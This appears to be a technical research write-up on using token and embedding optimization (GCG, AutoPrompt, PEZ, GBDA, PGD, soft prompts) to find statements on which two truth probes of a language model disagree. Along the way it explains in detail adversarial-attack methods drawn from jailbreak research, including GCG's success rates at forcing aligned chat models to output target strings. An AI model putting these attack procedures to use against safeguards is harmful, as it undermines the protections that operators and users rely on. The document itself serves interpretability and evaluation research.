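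Optimal experimental design applies the same reasoning to whole experiments. A researcher works out what each rival theory predicts for every possible experiment, then runs the experiment with the largest expected information gain. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2023) explains how to do this when the theories are simulations whose probabilities can't be calculated directly. Golan and colleagues considered this approach for their images but used the simpler minimum because the full calculation required strong assumptions about how human responses relate to each model. With two probes and a yes-or-no label, the calculation is the one-line formula above.

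Inputs optimized to make models disagree can reveal differences that ordinary inputs miss. In the study of face perception by Golan, Guo and colleagues, 30 people judged randomly chosen pairs of faces and another 30 judged pairs chosen to cover a range of similarities. Neither set was enough to identify which of the six networks best modelled human judgement. A third group of 30 judged faces optimized to make the networks disagree, and one network matched their judgements significantly better than the other five. A second optimized set gave the same result.

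All of these calculations assume that one of the candidates is right. In *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018) tuned the payoffs of a simple two-player game to separate three theories of how people play it. Their settings were cheaper and more informative than those experts recommended. But the best-fitting theory varied between experiments, so they added a fourth, a simple model of learning from rewards, which fitted the data better than the other three. In the 2019 image study, the controversial images for most pairs of standard classifiers looked meaningless to people, whose answers matched neither classifier.

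Truth probes could fail in the same way, and the labels would show it. When A gives 0.9 and B gives 0.1 to each statement in a set, about 90% of the labels should be "true" if A is right and about 10% if B is. A result near 50% would fit neither probe, and the researcher would need a third.

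## Searching over tokens with gradients

Even a short statement has far too many possible rewordings to score each one on the disagreement objective. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a 12-token statement has about 1.5 million variants that differ from it by one token. Scoring them all exactly would mean running the model 1.5 million times to choose a single edit.

Text is harder to optimize than an image. An optimizer can change every pixel of an image slightly in the direction that raises its objective, but the smallest possible edit to text swaps one token for another, and the new embedding may be far from the old one.

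Testing the whole vocabulary is practical if only one token can change. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in the vocabulary as a single-token answer to a question, using ten reward models, which are networks that rate answers by how much people would prefer them. But two open positions would give a Llama 3 model 16 billion combinations, and for longer answers they switched to a gradient-guided search.

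### Estimating every swap at once

Gradient-guided search rewrites the choice of token as a calculation that has a gradient. A one-hot vector has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix, which has one row per token, gives the chosen token's row, the same embedding that the model would normally look up in a table. Cardoso and colleagues explain that this multiplication has a gradient, unlike a table lookup. Standard software can therefore compute a slope for every entry of the one-hot vector, including the entries for tokens that aren't in the statement.

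Suppose the token at one position is u, with embedding e_u. Let D be the disagreement objective and g its gradient with respect to that embedding. If we replace u with v and assume that D keeps changing at its current rate all the way from e_u to e_v, then

D(v) − D(u) ≈ g · (e_v − e_u)

This is a first-order estimate. By the chain rule, the slope for token v's entry in the one-hot vector is g · e_v, so the estimate equals the slope for v minus the slope for u. Multiplying the embedding matrix by g gives the slopes for the whole vocabulary in one operation. The slope for u is the same for every replacement at a given position, so the program can ignore it when ranking replacements there.

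For the smooth minimum, D = −log(e^(−s_A) + e^(s_B)), the gradient is a weighted combination of the gradients of the two probe scores:

g = q∇s_A − (1 − q)∇s_B, where q = e^(−s_A) / (e^(−s_A) + e^(s_B))

The probe further from its target gets more weight. If both probes give a score of 1, q is 0.12, and 88% of the weight goes to lowering B's score. Since the two scores usually move together, this will lower A's score too. A search that starts from an ordinary true statement will therefore tend to lower both scores toward zero. When s_A equals −s_B, the weights are equal, and only changes in the difference between the scores count. The backward pass only has to cover the layers below the activation the probes read.

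The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists two assumptions behind estimates of this kind. The first is that the rest of the input stays fixed, which holds if the program changes one token at a time. The second is that the objective is close to linear around the current text, which is much more doubtful because swapping a token can change the embedding by a large amount.

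### One step with a five-word vocabulary

A small invented example shows how the estimate can go wrong. Take the statement "The lake is deep." and let only the last word change. The vocabulary has five words, each with an embedding of two numbers, (x, y). With the rest of the sentence fixed, suppose the probe scores are

s_A = x
s_B = x − 3y + y²

The word "deep" has the embedding (1, 0), so both scores are 1 and both probes label the statement true. At this point, s_A rises by 1 for each unit of x, while s_B rises by 1 for each unit of x and falls by 3 for each unit of y. With q = 0.12, the gradient of D is

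g = 0.12 × (1, 0) − 0.88 × (1, −3) = (−0.76, 2.64)

The table compares the estimated change in D with the true change for each possible replacement:

| New word | Embedding | Estimated change | s_A | s_B | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salty | (2, 3) | **+7.17** | 2 | 2 | −0.89 |
| cold | (1, 1) | +2.64 | 1 | −1 | **+1.43** |
| wide | (0, 0) | +0.76 | 0 | 0 | +0.43 |
| blue | (2, −1) | −3.40 | 2 | 6 | −4.87 |

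"Salty" has by far the highest estimate, but it makes the objective worse. Extending the current slope to y = 3 predicts a score of −7 for probe B. This prediction leaves out the y² term, because its slope is zero at y = 0. At y = 3 that term adds 9, so B's actual score is 2. Both probes now label the statement true more confidently than before.

A program that relied on the estimate alone would choose "salty". If it instead ran the model on the three words with the highest estimates, it would choose "cold", which A labels true and B labels false, without testing "blue". Skipping one word out of four saves little computation, but a search over 128,000 tokens is possible only because the program can skip nearly all of them.

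### From HotFlip to GCG

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used the first-order estimate to find small edits that make a text classifier give the wrong answer. They mostly swapped single characters, estimating the best swap with one forward and one backward pass. For whole words in film reviews, they allowed only replacements likely to preserve the meaning. They could change the classifier's answer with one or two such swaps on only 2% of the reviews it had got right. A search for disagreement between truth probes doesn't need this restriction. It can allow a swap that turns a true statement into a false one, because someone labels the final statement afterwards.

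*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) combined the estimate with exact testing, an approach adapted from earlier work by Eric Wallace and colleagues. The program picked one position, shortlisted the k tokens with the highest estimates, ran the model on each and kept the best. It was used to find words that, when added to a film review, would lead a language model to fill in a blank with a word revealing the review's sentiment. The objective did not reward readable text, and the best addition for the model RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". It gave 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for the hand-written "this movie was".

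Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), differs from AutoPrompt only in which replacements it tests. At each step, AutoPrompt tests replacements at a single position, whereas GCG tests a random sample from the shortlists for all positions. When the task was to make a model output one exact string, this change raised the success rate from 25% to 88% of strings on Vicuna-7B and from 3% to 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the same number of tests per step.

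To search for a statement that A labels true and B labels false, GCG would run as follows:

1. Choose a starting statement and decide which tokens may change. If the probes read the activation at the final full stop, the full stop stays fixed.
2. Run the model on the statement and compute s_A, s_B and D.
3. Run a backward pass from D to the one-hot vectors. This gives a slope for every token in the vocabulary at every open position.
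4. At each open position, shortlist the k tokens with the highest slopes.
5. Create a batch of candidate statements. For each one, pick an open position at random and replace its token with a random token from that position's shortlist.
6. Discard any candidate whose tokens would change if the program wrote it out as text and read it back in.
7. Run the model on each remaining candidate and compute D exactly.
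8. Move to the candidate with the highest D and return to step 3.

The original experiments used shortlists of 256 tokens, batches of 512 candidates and 500 steps. With 11 open positions, the shortlists would contain 2,816 of the 1.4 million possible swaps, and each step would test about 500 of those 2,816. Step 6 is not part of the original algorithm.

In step 8, GCG moves to the best candidate in the batch even if it scores lower than the current statement. This can help the search escape a local maximum, but the last statement may not be the best one found, so the program should record the best statement so far.

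A researcher could start from the software released with *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), which contains GCG and more than a dozen other optimizers and lets the user replace the objective. One of its example objectives pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction, and the disagreement objective would need only a little more code. The paper also compares 14 optimizers with equal compute, though on attacks rather than on probes.

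### Tokens that change when read back

Step 6 is necessary because different token sequences can spell the same text. In an example from *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025), tokens 9673 and 20908 together spell "consistent". But the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, converts "consistent" into the single token 173878.

If a search ends on the two-token version, the statement would look normal to the person labeling it, but the probe scores would belong to a token sequence that the model would never receive from ordinary text. Typing in the statement would produce one token fewer, which would change the activations from that point on, including the one at the full stop, and might remove the disagreement.

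The problem is rare in model-generated text. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* reports that 99.5% of tokens matched on average after being converted to text and back. But small error rates add up over a long text. *Look It Up* (2026) cites measurements on Llama 2 7B in which fewer than 0.3% of tokens changed, yet 33.6% of 200-token texts contained at least one change. At the same rate, about 2% of 12-token statements would be affected. The rate is probably higher for a token search, which produces combinations of tokens that rarely occur in normal writing.

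The remedy is to convert each candidate's tokens to text and back, and discard the candidate if the tokens differ. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) added this check to their runs of GCG in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. *Look It Up* checks a text after every new token, and each round trip took 0.7 milliseconds on average. At that speed, checking 512 candidates would take about a third of a second. *Look It Up* compares only the number of tokens, but a probe search should compare the tokens themselves. If the statement is part of a longer prompt, the check has to cover the whole prompt, because a new token can merge with the fixed text beside it.

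### How well the estimate ranks swaps

While developing ADAPT, an optimizer for finding prompts that activate features from sparse autoencoders, Cardoso and colleagues studied how often the first-order estimate fails in a real model. Their main comparison of optimizers covered 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

To test the estimate, they took 50 of these features and chose the best and worst earlier GCG run for each. Along each run, they tried extra swaps from a shortlist of 1,024 tokens and recorded which ones increased the feature's activation. Improving swaps were about equally common at every rank in the shortlist, from the token with the highest slope to the one ranked 1,000th. But the largest gains were concentrated near the top, so the top ranks contributed a disproportionate share of the total improvement.

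Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so all 1,024 ranks in the shortlist fall within the top 0.4%. When Cardoso and colleagues sampled swaps from the entire vocabulary instead, improvements were more common among tokens with better slopes. The estimate therefore seems to be good at ruling out most of the vocabulary but poor at ordering the tokens that remain. This supports GCG's practice of testing a random sample from a long shortlist instead of only the top few tokens.

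They also tried swaps that the model itself considered likely at that point in the text, regardless of gradient. Many of these also improved the activation, and they clustered at both ends of the gradient ranking. The tokens at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting, which a search that relies only on gradients would almost never try. This could be a serious gap for truth probes, since quotation marks can turn a claim into a report of what someone else claimed.

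### Dead ends and starting points

Even with exact testing, GCG often gets stuck on a text that no single swap can improve. To measure how much this depends on luck, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG six times on each of 50 features, weighted toward ones that had been difficult for GCG. For each feature, three runs started from a prompt that a language model had written and three from a string of random tokens.

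Runs with the same starting prompt differed only in their random choice of candidates, yet the median gap between the best and worst of them was 0.20 of the feature's highest activation on a large dataset. The model-written start did better than the random one in 62% of configurations. This is weak evidence about model-written starts in general, because the experiment used only one prompt of each kind. Cardoso and colleagues had also picked those two because they had produced the best and worst average results in an earlier test of six prompts.

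In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) found an even wider spread. They developed evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), a form of GCG that also rewards fluent text. They ran it 60 times on one neuron in the model Pythia-12B, each time from a different random start. The highest activation found in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

Thompson and colleagues point out one cause of dead ends in the search. Many words consist of two tokens, and changing only one usually produces a broken word. Replacing the whole word might improve both the objective and the fluency of the text, but a search that swaps one token at a time has to pass through the broken version first. This would often affect a search for divisive statements, because most factual statements contain names of people or places, which often take several tokens. Thompson and colleagues suggest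 letting the search insert and delete tokens, and averaging gradients over several similar texts to get a better estimate. EPO itself restarts every 30 steps by discarding all its prompts except one.

A researcher comparing two truth probes should therefore run the search many times from different statements. Another reason to start from real statements rather than random tokens is that they already make a claim that can be true or false.

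### How ADAPT tries to avoid dead ends

ADAPT starts with a beam search, which builds prompts one token at a time without using gradients. The search keeps a set of the best partial texts so far, called the beam. For each text, it samples several possible next tokens from the model's predictions, then scores all the extended texts and keeps the best as the new beam. A single forward pass provides both the score of a text and the predictions for extending it. BEAST, an earlier optimizer, uses only this kind of search.

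Adding tokens only at the end causes a problem if the objective depends on the last token. Cardoso and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature that responds only to the token "foo". The beam search would produce "foo foo foo", because each new token has to trigger the feature again, even if improving the earlier words might have worked better. ADAPT's beam search therefore also inserts tokens in the middle of a text.

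ADAPT then improves the best prompts by swapping tokens. On average, it uses GCG's gradient shortlist half the time and otherwise samples replacements from the model's predictions to find improvements that gradients miss. The experiments used prompts of 10 tokens and 25 rounds of swaps.

To keep the prompts varied, ADAPT divides them into three groups, each descended from a separate beam. Each group always keeps its two best prompts. The remaining places go to the candidates that most improve on their own group's previous best, and no group can take more than twice its proportional share. Without this rule, slight variations of one early successful prompt could fill the population. ADAPT also penalizes improbable text more heavily in later rounds.

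ADAPT found a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the 486 features, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST on 84.0%. GCG did well in early layers but worse in later ones, and BEAST slightly outperformed it in the last layers. GCG and BEAST tended to fail on different features, which helps explain why combining beam search with gradient swaps worked better than either method alone.

These results come from short runs of about 80 seconds per feature. GCG used six prompts, 32 candidates per prompt and 50 steps, so it made at most 9,600 tests, compared with 256,000 under the settings from 2023. A longer GCG run might narrow the gap, although extra steps don't help a search that is already stuck. The comparison also put EPO at a disadvantage, because it measured only activation, while EPO also optimizes for fluency.

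Most of this design would transfer easily to truth probes. Separate groups and mixed swaps work with any objective that has a gradient. The beam search is less suitable because it has to score unfinished text. "The lake is" makes no claim, and adding a full stop gives the probes something to score but doesn't make the text true or false. It would be simpler to skip the beam search, fill each group with complete statements on different topics, and start with the swaps.

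### From sparse features to probe directions

The features that ADAPT targets are sparse, meaning they are inactive on most text. Some respond to a single token, which Cardoso and colleagues compare to a needle in a haystack. A truth probe is dense because it scores every statement, and almost any edit changes that score a little. A search using probe scores therefore always has a gradient to follow, but many edits unrelated to truth can also improve its objective slightly.

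Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on dense directions. They chose 50 random directions at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B and searched for prompts whose activations lay as far as possible along each one. EPO got further than 1,024 random prompts or the best match in 100 million tokens of real text when there was no limit on how improbable its text could be, but the real text did slightly better when there was. EPO also made much less progress in the middle layers, where truth probes usually work best.

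The difference between two truth probes may be a harder target than a random direction. Thompson and colleagues noticed that some of their random directions were much easier to reach than others. Ying and colleagues found that probes can agree on ordinary text because they differ only along directions in which activations barely vary. The difference between two well-matched probes is therefore likely to be one of the harder directions to reach, at least for text that resembles ordinary writing.

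De Schamphelaere and colleagues got less encouraging results. They recorded activations from layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B on real documents, then searched for new text that would produce activations in the same direction. On 64 targets, GCG reached an average cosine of 0.39 and EPO 0.40. The best match in 10 million tokens of existing text averaged about 0.56. They also trained a language model to write text for any given direction, and a single attempt averaged 0.75. They mention that this model could take a linear probe's weights as input, but they didn't test any probes.

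Token search would probably work better on two truth probes than it did in this experiment. Each search ran only once, from 32 random tokens, and optimized a slightly different cosine from the one in the results. More importantly, the text had to match an activation across all 5,120 dimensions, whereas a disagreement search has to control only the two probe scores.

Token search has worked well on some other dense targets. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) computed a difference-of-means vector for answering in German, using the same calculation as for a difference-of-means truth probe. Adding this vector to a model's activations makes the model reply in German. Akar then used a version of GCG to find text that had the same effect on the activations at four layers. This text reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly and transferred well to other prompts and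 models. However, language is an easier target than truth, because almost any German word is evidence of German, while no single word makes a statement true.

Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, used GCG for a more precise task: finding pairs of tokens whose activations had a cosine within a given range only 0.05 wide. They started with two copies of the same token and replaced only the second until the cosine fell in the range. They collected 12 pairs for each of 17 ranges in each of six models. Because only one token changed, the search was far smaller than one over whole statements.

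None of these targets was the difference between two highly correlated scores, and using such a difference could make the gradient estimate more or less accurate. A typical swap might change both probe scores by about 1 but the difference between them by only 0.1. If the estimates for the two scores have independent errors of 0.3 each, the error in the difference will be around 0.4, much larger than the change itself. But if the two probes read the same activation, much of the error could be common to both and cancel out. A researcher can check this before a long search by testing a few thousand random swaps on several statements and comparing the true changes in D with the estimates. If the swaps with the highest estimates are no more likely to increase D than the rest, the gradient isn't worth computing, and it would be better to sample candidates from the model's own predictions.

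## Optimizing embeddings instead of words

A soft prompt is a sequence of input vectors that an optimizer can set to any values, whether or not they match the embeddings of real tokens. Because these vectors can change by tiny amounts, the optimizer can follow the gradient instead of testing token swaps. But people can't read or label the final vectors, and converting them into tokens often destroys the result.

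### The gradient-ascent loop

A soft search for input that A labels true and B labels false would run as follows:

1. Choose a starting statement and look up its embeddings. Keep some fixed, such as the one for the final full stop, and put the rest in a matrix Z with one row per open position.
2. Run the model on these vectors and compute s_A, s_B and the disagreement objective D.
3. Run a backward pass to get the gradient of D with respect to Z.
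4. Replace Z with Z + η∇D, where η is a small step size.
5. Return to step 2 until D stops rising.

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas a step of GCG takes about 500 forward passes to test its candidates.

### Why disagreement is easy to reach

Suppose first that a researcher could edit the activation h directly. Moving h a distance t against the probe's weights w lowers the score by t‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The shortest shift that brings a score of s to zero therefore has length

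|s| / ‖w‖

This is usually a small distance. If activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, two random statements would be about 90 units apart. Flipping a score that is one standard deviation above zero would take a shift of just over 1 unit. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so these numbers are only an illustration.

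To flip B without changing A's score, the shift has to be at right angles to w_A. If c is the cosine between the two weight vectors, the shortest such shift has length

|s_B| / (‖w_B‖ √(1 − c²))

At a cosine of 0.5, this shift is only 15% longer than the one that ignores A, but at 0.9 it is 2.3 times as long. The formula doesn't include the correlation between the probes' scores on ordinary text, because a direct edit can move the activation as easily along directions in which text barely varies as along any others.

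A soft prompt can't set the activation directly, because its vectors have to pass through the model's lower layers. But with 11 open positions and 4,096 numbers in each vector, the optimizer has 45,056 numbers to adjust and only two scores to control. It can very likely make most pairs of probes disagree.

### A soft input that fails when rounded

The invented example from the previous section shows how the effect can disappear. The statement was "The lake is deep.", only the last word could change, and a word with embedding (x, y) gave the scores s_A = x and s_B = x − 3y + y². Gradient ascent on the smooth minimum starts at the embedding of "deep" and ends at (1.125, 1.5), which doesn't belong to any word:

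| Input in place of the last word | Vector | s_A | s_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "deep", the starting word | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Soft input after one step of size 0.1 | (0.92, 0.26) | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Soft input at the end | (1.125, 1.5) | 1.125 | −1.125 |
| "salty", the nearest word by cosine | (2, 3) | 2 | 2 |
| "cold", the nearest word by distance | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The final soft input divides the probes more strongly than any word in the vocabulary. To get text back, the program must replace the vector with the nearest token. If it measures nearness by cosine similarity, it picks "salty" (0.998) over "cold" (0.990), and both probes label the result true. If it uses straight-line distance, it picks "cold", and the probes still disagree. But this is luck, because if the vocabulary didn't contain "cold", the nearest word would be "deep", and rounding to it would remove the disagreement.

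Akar measured this loss when optimizing inputs to imitate the German vector. With the vector added at a strength of 1, a soft prompt of 20 vectors made Gemma-2-2B reply in German to 29 of 30 test questions, compared with 16 for text found by token search. When Akar replaced each vector in the soft prompt with the nearest token by cosine similarity, the model never replied in German.

The gap between soft prompts and token search was sometimes smaller. Running the token search at higher numerical precision raised its result from 53.3% to 70%, which was within the variation between random seeds. On another model, Qwen3-1.7B, the soft prompt did worse than token search at a strength of 2 (70% versus 96.7%). Many of the soft prompt's outputs were empty, probably because the optimizer had pushed the activations to values the model couldn't handle.

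Rounded text is also weak evidence of what a soft prompt does. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, with a penalty that kept the vectors close to the embeddings of an unrelated text. On four of the tasks, the rounded vectors had at least 94% word overlap with the unrelated text, while accuracy fell by 2% or less. Matching the text while keeping accuracy high was harder with prompts of only four tokens and easier with larger models. A soft prompt that makes two truth probes disagree could therefore round to almost any sentence, and the sentence wouldn't explain the disagreement.

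Several methods try to close this gap by keeping the search close to real tokens from the start.

### Blending tokens with the Gumbel-softmax

GBDA, which Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, optimizes a table of preferences instead of free vectors. The table has a row for each open position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. At each position, the program converts the preferences θ into weights:

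π_j = exp((θ_j + g_j)/T) / Σ_v exp((θ_v + g_v)/T)

Here g_j is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, redrawn at every step, and T is a temperature. The model receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by π. This average blends many tokens when T is high, but nearly all the weight goes to the token with the highest θ_j + g_j when T is low. The noise makes that token a random draw from the probabilities that the preferences define. The program can therefore imitate sampling real text and still follow a gradient.

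Guo and colleagues converted the final probabilities back to text by sampling tokens from them and testing each sample until one worked, since some samples fail even after a successful optimization. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) instead took the most probable token at each position.

The method's weakness is that a blend of words can have an effect that none of the words has alone. In the lake example, an even blend of "deep" and "salty" has the vector (1.5, 1.5). Its scores are 1.5 and −0.75, so the probes disagree, although both label each of the two words true. The blend also has a higher D (0.36) than "cold" (0.31), the only single word that makes the probes disagree.

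Early results with this relaxation were mixed. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) used it to find short phrases that activated chosen neurons more strongly than those found by a simple search of existing text. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler) then tried it on BERT, a larger language model from Google. The optimization started from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that most activated the neuron, and often ended with a lower activation than that sentence had produced.

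They found two likely causes by changing only one word. In one run, the best word for the neuron was "hands", but it had little weight in the early blends. As the temperature fell, the program dropped it and was left with three word fragments that only weakly activated the neuron. In another case, the neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the words with the most similar embeddings, so there was no gradient leading to "for". Thompson and colleagues cite these failures as a reason for searching over tokens directly in EPO.

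GBDA did much better against classifiers. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% while keeping the texts similar in meaning to the originals. Many different words can change a classifier's output, whereas a neuron may respond to only one. A single truth probe is probably more like the classifier, but the difference between two similar probes could be as hard to optimize as a neuron.

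### Taking gradients only at real text

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduces PEZ, which optimizes free vectors but runs the model only on real tokens. At each step, PEZ rounds the vectors to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient for that text, and uses it to update the unrounded vectors. When the search ends, it rounds the vectors once more to get the final text.

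Keeping the unrounded vectors lets small steps add up. With a step size of 0.1 in the lake example, the first step moves the vector from (1, 0) to (0.92, 0.26), which still rounds to "deep". PEZ takes its next step from (0.92, 0.26) and reaches (0.85, 0.53), which rounds to "cold". A program that kept only the rounded vector would return to (1, 0) after every step.

But PEZ doesn't stop at "cold". The gradient there points toward higher y and stays the same as long as the vector rounds to "cold", so the vector keeps moving. After 36 more steps, it is closer to "salty" and the disagreement is gone. The program should therefore score the rounded text at every step and keep the best. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) does this when using PEZ to find a caption for an image, returning the best text from 3,000 steps.

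Even so, PEZ doesn't perform as well as a soft prompt. Wen and colleagues optimized prompts for GPT-2 Large to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A soft prompt reached 93.4% accuracy, PEZ reached 88.1%, and a fixed template with no optimized prompt reached 80.8%. But the PEZ prompts also worked on other models, which can't use a soft prompt made for GPT-2.

PEZ did far worse when only one text was correct. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) used it to try to recover 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small's activations. It recovered none of them, after an average of 102 minutes each. Searching for disagreement is easier because many texts might work, but Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that PEZ and GBDA performed worse than most other optimizers at equal compute.

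### Projecting onto mixtures of tokens

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2024) returned to blends but controlled them more tightly. Its method, projected gradient descent (PGD), directly optimizes the blend weights, which must be at least zero and add up to 1 at each position.

A gradient step usually breaks these rules, so the program moves the weights to the nearest values that satisfy them. Suppose a step leaves three tokens with weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The program subtracts 0.15 from each and replaces negative results with zero, which gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. This projection tends to remove weak tokens completely, while the softmax in GBDA leaves every token with some weight. A second projection then pushes the weights away from an even blend and toward a single token.

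After every step, the program takes the token with the highest weight at each position, scores that text exactly and keeps the best text so far. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which also uses PGD, converts the tokens to text and back, as a GCG search should. PGD can also adjust the length of the text by giving each position a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the model attends to it, so the search can add or remove a token gradually. This might help with names that take several tokens, which are hard to handle with one-token swaps.

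In one run on Falcon-7B-Instruct, PGD narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10. With 60 seconds of computing time per prompt, PGD attacks on Vicuna-7B succeeded on 87% of prompts, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. The timing favours PGD somewhat, because it processed 25 prompts in parallel and its time per prompt is an average over that batch.

Most of the gain over GBDA came from optimizing the weights directly. Adding variable length and the projection toward single tokens lowered the average loss from 0.092 to 0.078, but the standard errors were about 0.01, so this could be chance. The gap between blends and text also remained. Geisler and colleagues report that PGD sometimes ran for many steps without finding a better text, and that effective text seemed much harder to find than effective blends.

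### Choosing an activation and recovering its text

A researcher could instead start with an activation on which the probes disagree. A small shift from a real activation is enough to get one. The researcher would then look for text that produces it.

Work by Nikolaou and colleagues seems to make this possible. They proved that a standard language model is almost certain to be injective, meaning that no two different prompts give exactly the same activation at the last token. The proof covers models that start from random weights and train by gradient descent. They also made about 5 billion comparisons between the activations of real prompts and found no exact matches.

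They also built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt needs the activations at every position in one layer. It tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It uses a gradient to choose which tokens to try first. On the 20-token GPT-2 prompts that PEZ failed to recover, SipIt recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds.

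However, a point in activation space may not correspond to any text, even though injectivity guarantees that each text has its own activation. There are about 2 × 10⁶¹ sequences of 12 Llama 3 tokens, and each produces a single point in a continuous space of 4,096 dimensions, so nearly all of the space lies between these points.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that shifted activations almost certainly fall in the gaps between the activations that text can produce. Their theorem covers adding a difference of means, the vector that a difference-of-means probe uses as its weights. Even if someone chooses a shift to match another prompt's activation at one position, the two sequences of activations almost certainly diverge at the next. Mishra et al. also ran SipIt on shifted activations from real models, and it found no matching text.

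SipIt wouldn't help with a very small shift either. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt tolerates errors of less than half the distance between the two closest candidate activations at each position. If the researcher's shift is smaller than that, SipIt returns the original statement. The model's real activation for that statement doesn't include the shift, so the disagreement disappears. For larger shifts, SipIt isn't guaranteed to find any text.

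A disagreement search doesn't require the exact match that the theorem by Mishra and colleagues rules out. Any text works if its activation lies on the "true" side of A and the "false" side of B. Approximate matches can be good enough for other targets too. Adding the German vector to Gemma-2-2B's activations at a strength of 2 produced German replies to 90% of Akar's test questions, and text optimized to imitate those activations produced German replies to 86.7%.

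Bäuerle and Wexler had less success with approximate recovery in BERT. They saved all of a layer's activations for a sentence and searched for text that would reproduce them. The search recovered most of the words from early layers, but from later layers it sometimes returned words with similar meanings, such as "interests" for "duties". They then trained a linear classifier to separate "he" from "she" and shifted a pronoun's activation along the classifier's direction before searching. In one case the recovered text also changed "her" to "his" elsewhere in the sentence, but they couldn't reliably reproduce or predict such results.

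Even if approximate recovery worked well, matching a full activation would be harder than necessary, because maximizing D directly lets the search use any activation on which the probes disagree.

### Uses for soft search

A soft search can still provide an upper bound on the disagreement that text can produce. The embeddings of any text are among the values the vectors can take, so no text can score higher on D than the best soft prompt of the same length with the same positions open. Gradient ascent may not find the best soft prompt, so the researcher should run it from several starting statements and treat the highest result as an estimate of the bound.

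If repeated soft searches all stall at small margins, a token search is unlikely to be worth running. The two probes may be nearly identical. If they differ only by a small shift in their constants, for example, even a soft prompt can't produce large margins in opposite directions. For linear probes on the same activation, comparing the weights would reveal this similarity without a search, but the soft search also works for probes at different layers, where the weights aren't directly comparable.

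A high bound is much less informative, since free vectors can probably make most pairs of probes disagree. Restricting the search to blends of real token embeddings gives a tighter bound that still covers every text. The bound also applies only to D. Akar's empty replies from Qwen show that a soft prompt can score well on its objective while the model stops working normally.

The other use is to prepare a token search. If PGD leaves 10 plausible tokens at each of 11 positions, there are at most 110 single swaps to test, fewer than GCG tests in one step. The "hands" example shows that the best token may already be missing from this shortlist, so the program should also test some tokens outside it. It should then compare the result with a token search that uses the same amount of compute but starts from an ordinary statement, because the soft search may have no advantage after rounding.

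## Penalties for unnatural text

A token search that maximizes only the disagreement objective, D, will probably produce gibberish. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) used GCG to search for a question that would make a small Llama model answer "Sebastian Vettel", the name of a racing driver. The resulting string, which began "Bin whose_copy accused Plantae.VERSION roli Batman", did produce that answer. But it is unintelligible as a question, and nobody could label a similarly unintelligible statement true or false.

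The usual remedy is a fluency penalty, a term that lowers the objective when a language model assigns the text low probability. The penalty makes the text look more natural but usually lowers its score on the original target.

### Why gibberish scores highest

A language model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The cross-entropy of a text t with n tokens is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

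C(t) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Lower values of C mean more predictable text. The exponential of C is the text's perplexity. A perplexity of 40 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 40 equally likely tokens.

Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B to measure the cross-entropy of 12-token slices of the Pile, a large collection of text. The average was 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. That average corresponds to a perplexity of 40, so there are very roughly 40¹², or 2 × 10¹⁹, natural sequences of this length. Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2 × 10⁵⁶ sequences in total. Only about one in 10³⁷ is natural, and D has no term that favors natural text.

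Nando Tezoh and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of Bayes' rule. The most plausible text for a given goal is the one with the highest product of two factors: how well it achieves the goal and its prior probability. GCG maximizes only the first factor.

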